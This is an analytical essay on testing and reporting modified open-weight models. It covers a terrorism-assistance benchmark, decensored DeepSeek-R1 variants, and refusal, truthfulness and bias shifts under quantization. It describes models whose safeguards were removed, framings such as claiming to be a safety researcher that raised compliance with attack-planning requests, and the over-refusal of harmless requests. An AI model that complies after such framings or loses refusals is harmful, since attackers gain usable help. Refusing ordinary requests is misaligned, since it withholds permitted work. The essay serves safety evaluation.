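Tech Against Terrorism is a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. It measures only behaviour, but in much more detail than a count of refusals would. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced a pilot in July with 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts. In 15% of the responses, the model opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, which inflates refusal counts based on keywords.

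The second edition followed in October. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, the organisation tested 162 models on 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make, and ranked 134 of them. ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026) breaks the 162 down into 116 standard models, 13 fine-tuned for particular fields and 13 with their safeguards removed, leaving 20 unaccounted for.

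Each model gets a score out of 100 for how consistently it refuses, weighted by the severity of the subject. For example, if nine requests have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 5, a model that answers only the tenth has refused 90% of the requests but scores 64 out of 100 (9/14). The real weights may be quite different, but a score of this kind would count a request about weapons more heavily than one about song lyrics.

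A model fails the test if it scores below 90 or gives "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject", according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 of the 134 models tested gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and two passed provisionally. All 13 refusal-removed models failed.

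Failing a model for a single answer is a sensible way to catch rare but serious lapses, but it makes the result depend on the length of the test. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a failing answer to each request would fail about one time in four if 300 requests counted towards the rule, and nearly half the time if 600 did. So the failure of all 13 refusal-removed models is less striking than it sounds, given that most of the others failed too.

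The scores separate them much better. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and a refusal-removed version of it scored about 3. This is only half of a paired report because it has no capability score. Incoherent answers would probably raise a score, as they raised the refusal rate of the invented model B, so a score of 3 suggests that the modified model still writes relevant answers. But the benchmark doesn't test whether anyone could act on those answers, as Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges. The organisation also found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups use the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

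Adam Hadley, the organisation's director, argues in a commentary for the Combating Terrorism Center that tests should score a model's willingness to help separately from the quality of its help. A model that agrees and then answers badly needs a different remedy from one that refuses reliably. The reasoning behind a paired report is similar, although Hadley is concerned with the quality of dangerous answers rather than general ability.

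The stated purpose of a request also changed the results. The standard models gave usable answers to 1.9% of requests from a user who claimed to be a terrorist, and to 16.9% from one who claimed to be a safety researcher. For refusal-removed models, ČT24 reports a range of 87% to 92%. A modifier who reports a refusal rate from prompts with no stated purpose has measured only one of several possible rates. The original model's refusal rate is more likely to change with the wording, so the apparent effect of a modification also depends on the wording.

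These figures should not be compared with those from the July pilot, where adding a claim of research to requests raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Two of the pilot's 27 models were refusal-removed and complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, those two would account for about seven of the 17 percentage points. The second edition also used more requests and a different set of models. The fall from 17% to 1.9% is therefore not evidence that safeguards improved over the summer.

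Tech Against Terrorism recommends that developers filter hazardous material out of their training data, test before release how hard it is to strip a model's safeguards, and publish the results. Hadley wrote in the summer that he knew of no major open-weight release with such a test. For modified models, The National quotes a proposal that companies exclude copies that fail an independent test from search results, recommendations and app stores, and verify the identity of anyone who wants access. CBS News describes the proposal as a ban on stripped models in public repositories, and ČT24 quotes a demand that nobody offer or sell any model that fails. These three versions would lead to very different rules. Hugging Face has objected to some of the recommendations.

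None of these proposals would have the modifier report anything. What happens to a modified model would depend on tests by outsiders, so it matters how many models they can test, who pays them and how quickly they work.

### The limits of testing from outside

The Qwen test, the Gemma comparison and Tech Against Terrorism's second edition together cover at most 26 refusal-removed models. That is less than one per cent of the 3,471 original uncensored models (excluding thousands of compressed copies) that researchers have counted on Hugging Face. Academic surveys are also limited in coverage. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined the records of 8,608 repositories but put unsafe prompts to only a selection of the models. The volunteers chose popular models, which covers more users than a random selection would but provides no information about the rest. Abliterlitics tested only the full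 16-bit versions, not the compressed copies.

Cost may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Hadley told CBS News that his organisation can run its benchmark for $500, and Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertise models as uncensored or without safeguards. Testing them all would cost about $14.5 million if $500 is the price per model, or about $90,000 if it covered the whole run of 162 models. Neither figure includes the time people spend checking the answers. A capability test as thorough as Abliterlitics', which took 165 hours for 13 models, or nearly 13 hours each, would take longer. At that rate, testing 29,000 repositories on one graphics card would take more than 40 years.

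Even cheap tests need funding, and outside testers have interests of their own. Tech Against Terrorism, which funded its pilot itself and has the backing of several governments, now wants governments and developers to fund independent benchmarks, which could include its own. Abliterlitics promotes a testing toolkit. These interests are much weaker than a publisher's wish to see its own model do well, but developer funding would reintroduce some of that conflict of interest unless developers had no say over which results were published.

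Outside tests can also lag behind a model's release. Tech Against Terrorism found that versions of popular models with refusals removed appear online less than three days after the originals, and in one case within a day. The Gemma comparison took more than three weeks of testing, and the Qwen test came after people had already downloaded the model some 216,000 times. Whoever modifies a model can run the same tests before releasing it. Publishing results quickly has risks too. Tech Against Terrorism sent its findings to the companies it named on 8 October, and the results were in the news the next day, which left little time for anyone to find a mistake.

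Even timely, careful test results may never reach the people who need them. Anyone can propose a change to a model card on Hugging Face, but the owner decides whether to accept it. The Gemma comparison is on a separate page of the site, so someone who finds one of the twelve models through a search may never see it. The owner can also replace the files under the same name, and the old scores are then for files that are no longer there. A test result is useful only as long as readers can match it to the exact files tested, and the modifier is best placed to keep the two together.

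## How Perplexity and Microsoft reported their changes to DeepSeek-R1

Companies also publish modified models, and they can afford more testing than a volunteer with one graphics card. In early 2025, two American companies, Perplexity and Microsoft, retrained DeepSeek-R1 for much the same reason. The model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers. On subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, it refused to answer or repeated the official position. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, announced a version without this behaviour in February, as TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reported. GitHub (2025) added Microsoft's version to its catalogue of models on 17 April.

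Perplexity and Microsoft both wanted the model to keep refusing some requests, so a good report on such a change has to show that the model stopped refusing political questions and still refuses the other requests it refused before.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity opens its model card, *R1 1776*, by explaining that it retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. It promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" with the original's reasoning ability intact. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 user prompts that touched on them.

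To check the result, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 test questions in several languages. Human annotators and LLM judges assessed how often the model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the original model censored about 85% of its answers and R1 1776 censored none. Perplexity also put the questions to three American models and DeepSeek's own V3. GPT-4o censored 0% of its answers, o3-mini about 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 5% and V3 roughly 73%. If the judges had mistaken ordinary caution for censorship, the American models would probably have scored higher.

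With no censored answers in 1,000, the 95% Wilson interval for the censorship rate extends from 0 to about 0.4%. This interval applies only to questions like those in the test, and Perplexity chose the topics for both training and testing. The company doesn't state on the model card whether any test topic was missing from the training data, or how often the human and LLM judges disagreed.

Perplexity tested capabilities on MMLU, DROP (reading comprehension), MATH-500 and AIME 2024 (both competition mathematics), plus some unnamed internal benchmarks. R1 1776 and the original model scored within a few tenths of a point of each other, except on AIME, where R1 1776 got 79.8% and the original 80.96%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this gap is about a third of one problem. Perplexity concludes that the change had "no impact on its core reasoning capabilities", which is a broad conclusion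 to draw from four public benchmarks in English, since the model was retrained in several languages.

Perplexity made the same change to a smaller model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. The model card, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, has a table of results before and after the change. Censored answers fell from 80.53% to 0.2%, and none of the five public benchmark scores changed by more than 0.3 points. According to a footnote, Perplexity measured the original model's MMLU and DROP scores itself because DeepSeek's paper didn't include them. Perplexity presumably copied the original's other scores from that paper, in which case the AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA (graduate-level science) rows may compare results from different test set-ups.

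### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

In Microsoft's release post for MAI-DS-R1, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues write that the model should respond to blocked topics and also produce less harmful content. The first aim calls for fewer refusals and the second for more, so a single refusal rate couldn't have shown whether the change worked. The training data included about 350,000 examples on blocked topics and 110,000 on safety and when to decline.

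Microsoft tested responses on the blocked topics with 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 responded to 99.3% of them and R1 1776 to 99.1%, which means they failed to respond to about 23 and 30 prompts respectively. The difference is less than one standard error, so Microsoft is right to describe the two models as matching.

The result for the original is harder to interpret. Hassan and colleagues report that MAI-DS-R1 outperformed it by 2.2 times, which implies that the original responded to about 45% of the prompts. But they define the score as the share of previously blocked prompts that the updated model answers, and by that definition the original should score zero. Perhaps the original blocks a question on one attempt and answers it on the next, or perhaps Microsoft collected the prompts by topic without checking each one. Either way, the 2.2 figure depends heavily on how Microsoft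 chose the prompts.

Microsoft also had an internal language model rate each answer from 0 to 4 for "satisfaction". MAI-DS-R1 scored 2.1 times as high as the original and 1.3 times as high as R1 1776. The advantage over the original may only reflect answering more questions. If a refusal scores zero, a model that answers 2.2 times as many questions equally well would score 2.2 times as high, slightly more than Microsoft found. The advantage over R1 1776 can't come from answering more, since both models answer nearly everything. Hassan and colleagues suggest that R1 1776's answers follow a template and are sometimes less relevant. However, Microsoft's internal models also helped write the training answers, and an LLM judge can favour answers that resemble its own.

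Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, mistakenly reverses the main result in its summary, which reads "MAI-DS-R1 blocked 99.3% of samples". Earlier in the card, Microsoft defines that figure as the share of samples unblocked. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the retraining had failed.

Microsoft tested for harmful output with 320 prompts from HarmBench, which Abliterlitics also used. A publicly available classifier labelled the reasoning and the final answer separately, which is useful because a model like R1 could work out a harmful answer in its visible reasoning and then decline to give it. According to Hassan and colleagues, MAI-DS-R1 cut the rate of harmful output by more than half and did better than both other models in nearly all categories.

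On capability, Microsoft reports that MAI-DS-R1 is on par with the original in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent note | Remove political censorship and keep reasoning ability | Answer blocked topics, reduce harmful output and keep reasoning ability |
| Behaviour on blocked topics | Over 1,000 prompts; censored answers fell from about 85% to 0% | 3,300 prompts in 11 languages; responses rose from about 45% (implied) to 99.3% |
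| Behaviour on harmful requests | No test on the card | 320 prompts; harmful output fell by more than half |
| Capability | Four public benchmarks and some internal ones; nearly identical | Public benchmarks including code; on par |
| Unmeasured effects | None listed | General limitations, few of them tied to the change |

Both are paired reports with clearer intent notes than most community cards. They are weakest on unmeasured effects. Microsoft's card has a long section on limitations, but its warnings that the model may invent facts or keep its original biases would apply to almost any language model. Microsoft also writes that performance is "likely strongest in English and Chinese", which it could have checked against its own 11-language test.

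In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) added a summary of the training data that lists text as "not part of the training data", although the model card describes about 460,000 text examples.

### Side effects that the companies did and didn't look for

Retraining a model to stop evading political questions could also make it less likely to refuse harmful ones. Perplexity's model card includes no test for this, but Microsoft ran HarmBench on R1 1776 as well. Hassan and colleagues compare MAI-DS-R1 with each of the other models in their written findings, but don't say whether R1 1776 did worse than the original. They also print sample answers, including responses to a request for a romance-scam script. The original framed its reply as a guide to recognising scams, R1 1776 wrote the scammer's dialogue under a disclaimer, and MAI-DS-R1 refused. A single example chosen by a competitor can't show how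 often R1 1776 complies with harmful requests, but it is a good reason to measure this.

Microsoft also found a "significant regression" in R1 1776 on the Chinese part of MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems. Perplexity's public benchmarks are all in English and could not have detected this. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so if both models scored around 90%, the gap would have to exceed five points to be distinguishable from chance. Microsoft doesn't state on the card whether it means "significant" in the statistical sense, and Microsoft had an interest in finding a fault. But the retraining probably changed a lot about how the model responds in Chinese, so Perplexity should have tested its capability in Chinese too.

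Microsoft's reporting has a similar gap. Neither the post nor the card describes a test of how often MAI-DS-R1 refuses ordinary questions. About a quarter of Microsoft's training examples, the 110,000 on safety, come from the training data of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published what they trained it to decline. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler et al., 2025) lists 36 kinds of request that this data teaches a model to decline. Some are harmful, but others are only incomplete or treat the model as a person with preferences. MAI-DS-R1 may therefore decline harmless requests more often than the original does.

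### Accurate answers, or just more of them

Perplexity promised accurate answers, but its judges looked for evasion and censorship. An answer can be direct and still give the wrong date or invent a source. The Decoder notes that the company hasn't disclosed where it got the factual answers used in training, so readers can't check their accuracy at the source either.

Microsoft's satisfaction score doesn't fill this gap, because Microsoft describes it as a measure of whether an answer addresses the question. A false but relevant answer could therefore score 4 out of 4. Microsoft writes on the Azure version of the card that DeepSeek-R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets of training queries. This raises a further doubt, because a model that used to avoid a subject may still give a slanted account of it once it starts to answer.

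*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates hard censorship, where a model refuses, from soft censorship, where it leaves out critical elements. An answer about Tiananmen Square that described the students' demands but not the killings would count as a response in Microsoft's test. Perplexity's judges might have flagged it as overly sanitised, but the company's published figure doesn't separate refusals from omissions.

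A model's willingness to answer and its accuracy need separate tests. In a small example from Microsoft's sample answers, R1 1776 reproduced the lyrics of "Piano Man" on request, including the line about a "real estate novelist", but then wrongly gave the real lyric as "real estate broker". A tester could write down a few checkable facts for each political question, then count how many each model gets right, gets wrong and leaves out in each language. Neither company reports anything like this.

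### The quantized version that refused again

Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 from outside. Their software gets a model to list topics it might avoid, then makes six requests about each one and counts the topic as refused if at least half of the requests fail. An LLM groups similar topics. On Tulu 3, for which the kinds of refused request were public, the method found about 30 of the 36.

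At 16-bit precision, R1 1776 refused none of the politically sensitive topic groups. With the weights quantized to 8 bits, it refused ten of them, including Taiwan, human rights and sensitive historical events. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version described the protests, while the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and responded that it couldn't answer.

The result for the 16-bit version supports Perplexity's own result but doesn't prove that the model never refuses. With six requests per topic, a topic that the model declines 30% of the time would be counted as not refused about three times in four.

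A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's production service had been using the quantized version, and that this version was much more heavily censored than the one Perplexity had evaluated during development. Perplexity's customers had therefore been using a model that its report didn't describe. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Rager and colleagues present the finding as an argument for open-ended searches, because a fixed set of questions can miss refusals that nobody anticipated. That is true in general, but Perplexity's questions covered the topics that the 8-bit version refused. The same test would almost certainly have caught the problem if Perplexity had run it on the files it was serving.

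Nobody has established why the censorship came back. In the forum discussion *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, one commenter suggests that retraining changed the weights by less than the rounding step, so rounding undid the change. That can't be the full explanation, because small changes can survive rounding on average. If quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.01 and retraining raised each one by 0.001, nine in ten would round to the same value as before, but the tenth would rise by 0.01, so the average increase would still be 0.001. Rounding would add a lot of noise by replacing a small change in every weight with a large change in a few. This fits better with another suggestion in the discussion, that the effect of retraining was fragile and the rounding error broke it. A further suggestion, that quantization partly restored the 8-bit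 format in which DeepSeek trained R1, could apply to the full-size model but not to the one Rager and colleagues tested, which is a retrained Llama.

Whatever the cause, a behavioural result applies to particular files at a particular precision, and a report has to name both. Rager and colleagues recommend auditing the version people will use. Perplexity could have done that for its own service, but not for every copy made by others, and Hugging Face lists 12 quantized copies of the full R1 1776. It could still state on the model card that the 0% applies only to the 16-bit weights, and publish the test questions so that anyone who quantizes the model can repeat the test.

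Few people can run the version that the card describes, because its 671 billion weights take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits. Microsoft also offers a smaller 8-bit copy of MAI-DS-R1, but it doesn't state in its post or in the full version's card which precision it used to get the 99.3%. Users also have fewer ways to use the model without running it themselves. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, no provider has offered the model since 12 December 2025 on that service, which passes requests on to companies that host models.

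### Refusal and capability in one table: Hermes 4

Nous Research, an American company that retrains open-weight models, released Hermes 4 in August 2025. It describes the models as "neutrally-aligned", a vaguer statement of intent than Perplexity or Microsoft gave for their changes to DeepSeek-R1. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists refusal test results in the same tables as results for knowledge, mathematics and programming.

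The RefusalBench test has 166 handwritten prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 judges the responses, and the score is the average of five runs. Higher scores mean fewer refusals, except in three categories, including self-harm and human trafficking, where refusals score points. The largest Hermes 4, made from Llama 3.1 405B, scored 57.1 with reasoning switched on and 43.2 with it off. Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7. The gap is far larger than chance would produce, but the capability tables don't include Llama, so readers can't tell whether the retraining reduced the model's capabilities, or by how much.

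The smallest Hermes 4 comes closer to a paired report. Nous made it from Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, and both models appear in every row. These are some of the scores with reasoning on:

| Test | Qwen3 14B | Hermes 4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | 42.2 | 74.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.5 | 55.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.2 | 42.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 91.6 | 74.8 |

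Nous's new model scored lower than Qwen's on 15 of the 17 tests other than RefusalBench, and the programming gap is more than five standard errors. If Nous had reported only MMLU, its model would have looked about as capable as Qwen's. Nous deserves credit for publishing results that make its model look worse.

Retraining may not have caused these gaps, however. Teknium and colleagues write in one place that they started from Qwen3 14B, and in another that they started from Qwen3 14B-base, the version that Alibaba had not yet trained to hold conversations. If they started from the base version, the table compares Nous's and Alibaba's training of the same model, and a low score for Hermes 4 means that Alibaba's training worked better, not that Nous damaged a finished model.

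The RefusalBench score is also hard to convert into a refusal rate, because it combines refusals that Nous wants with refusals that it doesn't. If the prompts were spread evenly over the categories, a model that refused everything would score about 9. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 4.79. The three reversed categories may have fewer prompts than average, or the model may have answered some self-harm prompts with supportive advice that the judge didn't count as a refusal. Nous publishes the models' test answers, so readers should be able to calculate the actual refusal rates.

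## Accuracy tables for quantized models

Nous Research retrained Qwen3 14B to change its behaviour, whereas people who quantize a model want a smaller copy that works just like the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls such a copy a "drop-in replacement". The obvious way to support a claim that the copy works like the original is to run both models on the same benchmarks and print the scores side by side, so publishers of quantized models often supply the capability half of a paired report without being asked.

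Red Hat, an American software company that publishes quantized copies of many popular models, adds a column called recovery:

recovery = 100 × copy's score / original's score

These results come from two Red Hat model cards, *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it-FP8-dynamic* and *Phi-4-reasoning-FP8-dynamic*. The models are quantized versions of originals from Google and Microsoft, and both store most of their weights at 8 bits.

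| Model | Benchmark | Original | Copy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma 26B | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 43.7% | 42.3% | 96.8% |
| | GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.1% | 65.7% | 102.5% |
| | IFEval (following instructions) | 87.9% | 86.2% | 98.1% |
| | GSM8K (arithmetic) | 94.3% | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| | MMLU (knowledge) | 53.9% | 50.5% | 93.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | AIME 2025 | 61.3% | 64.6% | 105.4% |
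| | GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 66.5% | 102.9% |
| | MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.0% | 88.6% | 98.4% |
| | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 76.5% | 76.9% | 100.5% |

All nine rows are capability benchmarks. The seven benchmarks Red Hat lists for a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also all test capability. According to its documentation, Red Hat runs accuracy tests with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which also includes TruthfulQA, so it could add a row on truthfulness without building anything new.

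Recovery, the quantized model's score as a percentage of the original's, puts different tests on one scale but can make a loss look smaller than it is. If a score falls from 94% to 92%, recovery is 97.9%, but the quantized model gets a third more questions wrong. On multiple-choice tests, recovery also includes points a model could get by guessing, which would score about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. DiffusionGemma's quantized copy kept 93.7% of the original's MMLU score, but only 88% of the points above that 25%.

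Several recoveries are above 100%. Rounding the weights is unlikely to have made Phi-4-reasoning better at mathematics, and its gain on AIME is one problem in 30. If chance can raise a score by 5%, it can also hide a loss of that size. DiffusionGemma's gain on GPQA Diamond is about three of 198 questions, well within one standard error. Its 3.4-point drop on MMLU, a much longer test, is more than five standard errors, so the quantized model did lose accuracy.

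Red Hat averages most scores for a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash over three runs, and the AIME score over eight. Averaging reduces the noise from random word choice, but not from AIME's small number of problems.

Quantized models often score close to the originals. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Deployment-ready reasoning with quantized DeepSeek-R1 models*, report near-perfect recovery for 8-bit copies on every reasoning benchmark they ran, except for one version of the smallest model, which recovered 97%. For NVFP4, a newer 4-bit format from NVIDIA, Red Hat (2026) reports that recovery improves with model size and that smaller models vary more.

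### Answer flips

A quantized copy can have a recovery of 100% and still give different answers from the original. Suppose the original gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. The copy gets 50 of those wrong, but correctly answers 50 that the original missed. Both models score 80%, but their results differ on 100 questions, or 10%.

Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips. They count only answers that go from right to wrong or wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong option to another would raise their MMLU figures by about 43%.

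In any question-by-question comparison, only the flips add noise to the net change. In the example, the standard error of the net change is √100/1,000, or one point, so the identical scores are compatible with a real loss of up to two points.

Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within two points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which kept the weights at 8 bits, had a negligible number of flips. Harder tests generally had more flips. On TriviaQA, a fairly easy quiz, 2–4% of answers flipped, compared with 12–30% on GSM8K.

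The gains nearly match the losses, even though a wrong answer has several options to move to and only one of them is right. Dutta and colleagues explain that when a model answers correctly, its preferred option usually has a large lead over the next one, so rounding error rarely overturns it. Wrong answers tend to have smaller leads and so change more often. In a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

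If the original model answered 630 of 1,000 questions correctly, these rates would mean that about 32 right answers became wrong and 49 wrong answers changed to a different option. If about half of those 49 became right, the quantized copy would gain 24 right answers. Its score would fall by less than one point, although 56 answers had switched between right and wrong.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates the number of flips from their direction:

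copy's score = original's score + flips × (2f − 1)/N

Here f is the share of flips that are gains and N is the number of questions. With 100 flips in 1,000 questions, the score is unchanged if half are gains and falls by two percentage points if only 40 are. KL divergence doesn't distinguish gains from losses. According to earlier work cited in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), it tracks how much two models disagree, not which of them is right.

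A flip may be harmless. Someone who needs a model for exam-style questions may not care which ones it gets right, and Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy might be enough if the benchmark closely matches the task. But they found that copies with many flips did significantly worse in open-ended conversations, which an accuracy table doesn't cover. A company that has tested the original on its own cases also can't assume the copy will pass the same ones.

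A publisher who has already tested both models can count flips without running more tests. The test commands on the Phi-4-reasoning card include an option to save detailed results, but the table gives only the totals.

### Refusals in quantized copies

Flips matter more if behaviour can change while capability scores stay level. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, checked for this in 45 quantized copies of six small models of up to about seven billion parameters. In nine copies, the refusal rate on harmful requests was at least 10 percentage points lower than the original model's, while a text-quality score rose or fell by no more than two points. A tenth copy also had a refusal drop of at least 10 points, but its quality score fell by slightly more than two points.

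Seven of the nine came from AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. The most extreme was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5 points.

That quality score, though, measures how closely a model's text matches a reference answer and isn't a capability benchmark. A rise of 8.5 points should also worry anyone who wanted an exact copy. A publisher who investigated every change of more than two points, in either direction, would have caught only five of the ten.

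Kadadekar's results are much more reassuring for another family of formats, which people use to run models on their own computers with llama.cpp. Kadadekar tested 22 copies at four levels, from Q4_K_M (between four and five bits per weight) up to 8 bits. As measured by an LLM judge, none of their refusal rates changed by more than 2.7 points, although one Q4_K_M copy failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks.

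In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three models of three to four billion parameters with their quantized copies, under conditions designed to weaken refusals. In one test of 562 harmful requests, the share of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2% at 4 bits. In another test of 400 prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

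The Llama copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests with similar wording, which qualifies its apparent gain in safety. The Qwen2.5 increase is 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels, with an interval from 6 to 33, but only 6.2 points by the LLM judge's. Many answers were cut off after 128 tokens, and the judge was less likely to count an answer as compliant if it had only begun to comply.

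Kaya then replaced the real rounding error with random errors of the same size, six times for each of the two models whose behaviour had changed. Some of these shifted behaviour by several points, but the average effect was close to zero. Scaling the real error up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The direction of the change therefore came from how each copy was rounded, not from a general tendency of 4-bit models to refuse more or less. Q4_K_M copies of the same two models showed no significant change, which fits Kadadekar's finding.

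Half of Llama's rounding error lowered compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed the probabilities the model assigned to ordinary text. Kaya ran no task benchmarks, so the experiment can't show whether a recovery table would have missed the problem.

None of Kaya's 8-bit copies had a significant change in its overall rate after correction for the number of tests. The judge's label still changed for between 3% and 10% of prompts in the first test, but these changes in behaviour largely cancelled out. A publisher who finds one prompt that the original refused and the copy answers has therefore learned very little unless the overall rates also differ.

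Some 4-bit copies get nearly the same safety ratings from people as the original model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists assess 1,067 answers from each of four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The linguists rated 90.6% of the original's answers as safe, compared with 90.8% for a 4-bit copy made with the QUIK method and 78.8% for a 2-bit copy made with another method. About half of the drop for the 2-bit copy came from more unsafe answers, and most of the rest came from gibberish or repetition.

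An LLM judge rated QUIK the safest of three 4-bit methods for Llama but the least safe for Mistral 7B, where the share of safe answers fell from 84.8% to 76.4%.

Multiple-choice safety tests can also miss a loss of refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues tested the models on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The original Llama and a version with refusals removed both averaged 73.9%, although the linguists had rated only 58.7% of the modified version's answers as safe. A recovery table that included SafetyBench would therefore show 100% for a model that no longer refuses much.

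### Truthfulness and bias

Quantization to 4 bits seems to affect truthfulness only slightly in most cases. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models to judge simple statements as true or false. Llama 3.1 8B got 97.2% right, and its two 4-bit copies got 95.1% and 96.8%. On TruthfulQA's MC1 questions, the same copies scored 2.2 and 2.3 points lower than the original, about one standard error each. Two 2-bit copies scored 6.7 and 8.0 points lower.

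At least one 4-bit copy was much less accurate than its original. Qwen2.5-14B correctly judged 91.8% of statements joined by "and". Its GPTQ copy scored 93.4%, but its AWQ copy scored only 73.7%. A user told only that 4-bit copies are nearly as truthful as their originals would have no reason to expect this drop.

The results for bias are more mixed. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models at several levels of precision and ran MMLU alongside the bias tests. One of the bias tests, BBQ, includes questions that can't be answered from the text provided, and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. Lower scores are better.

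| Model and precision | MMLU | MMLU recovery | BBQ bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 63.1% | | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit GPTQ | 62.9% | 99.7% | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit AWQ | 64.8% | 102.7% | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 79.7% | | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, 8-bit AWQ | 79.9% | 100.3% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, 4-bit AWQ | 78.7% | 98.7% | 1.6 |

A table of MMLU scores would show no problem with the 4-bit Llama copy, yet its bias score nearly doubled. Both Llama increases are statistically significant but small on a scale that runs to 100. Qwen's bias didn't change significantly in either copy. Across the study, 8-bit weights mostly left bias close to the original's, and stronger quantization made the models less likely to produce toxic text. Marcuzzi and colleagues ran each test once and made many comparisons, so a few of the significant results are probably due to chance.

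Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized copies of ten models on 13 sets of questions. After correction for multiple tests, only 11.4% of the overall bias scores had changed significantly, with about as many improving as getting worse. Even where the overall score hadn't changed significantly, up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased. As in Dutta and colleagues' study, the answers that changed were mostly those the original model had given with low confidence. Answers changed four to six times as often in 4-bit copies as in 8-bit copies.

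An average can also hide changes that differ between social groups. Hua and colleagues found that bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. Someone using a quantized copy to screen job applications would need the results for each group.

### Whether quantized copies need behavioural tests

Publishers of quantized copies don't mean to change anything about the model. That justifies a short intent note but not skipping the tests, since the copies that lost refusals in Kadadekar's study weren't meant to lose them. The tests are also easier to interpret when no change is intended, because any clear change in refusals, in either direction, is a defect.

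The number of copies is a stronger argument. Wei and colleagues counted almost 125,000 quantized models on Hugging Face, and Kaya's results suggest that you can't learn much about one copy by testing another that was rounded differently. But many of these uploads are probably near-duplicates. If two people round the same original with the same version of a simple tool and the same settings, they should get the same weights, and one test would cover both. This works less well for methods that use sample text, because different samples can produce different weights.

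A compliance test would add little compute for publishers who already run long benchmarks. The AIME scores on the Phi-4-reasoning card are consistent with eight runs of 30 problems, and Red Hat allowed up to 24,000 tokens per answer, so those scores could have taken as many as 5.8 million tokens per model. Kaya's test of 400 prompts, at no more than 128 tokens each, took at most 51,200 tokens and measured the change in Llama's compliance to within about four points either way. A model that reasons before it answers would need more tokens, as would using an LLM judge, but the test would still be a small part of the total. Even this may be too much to ask of a volunteer who uploads dozens of copies and runs no benchmarks.

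Kadadekar proposes a less demanding check, which tests whether a copy's refusals still begin in the usual way. It flagged all ten of the problem copies and cleared 23 of the 45. However, Kadadekar tuned it on the same copies and warns that it needs recalibrating for other set-ups. The publisher still has to run the harmful prompts, so the check mainly reduces the work of judging the answers.

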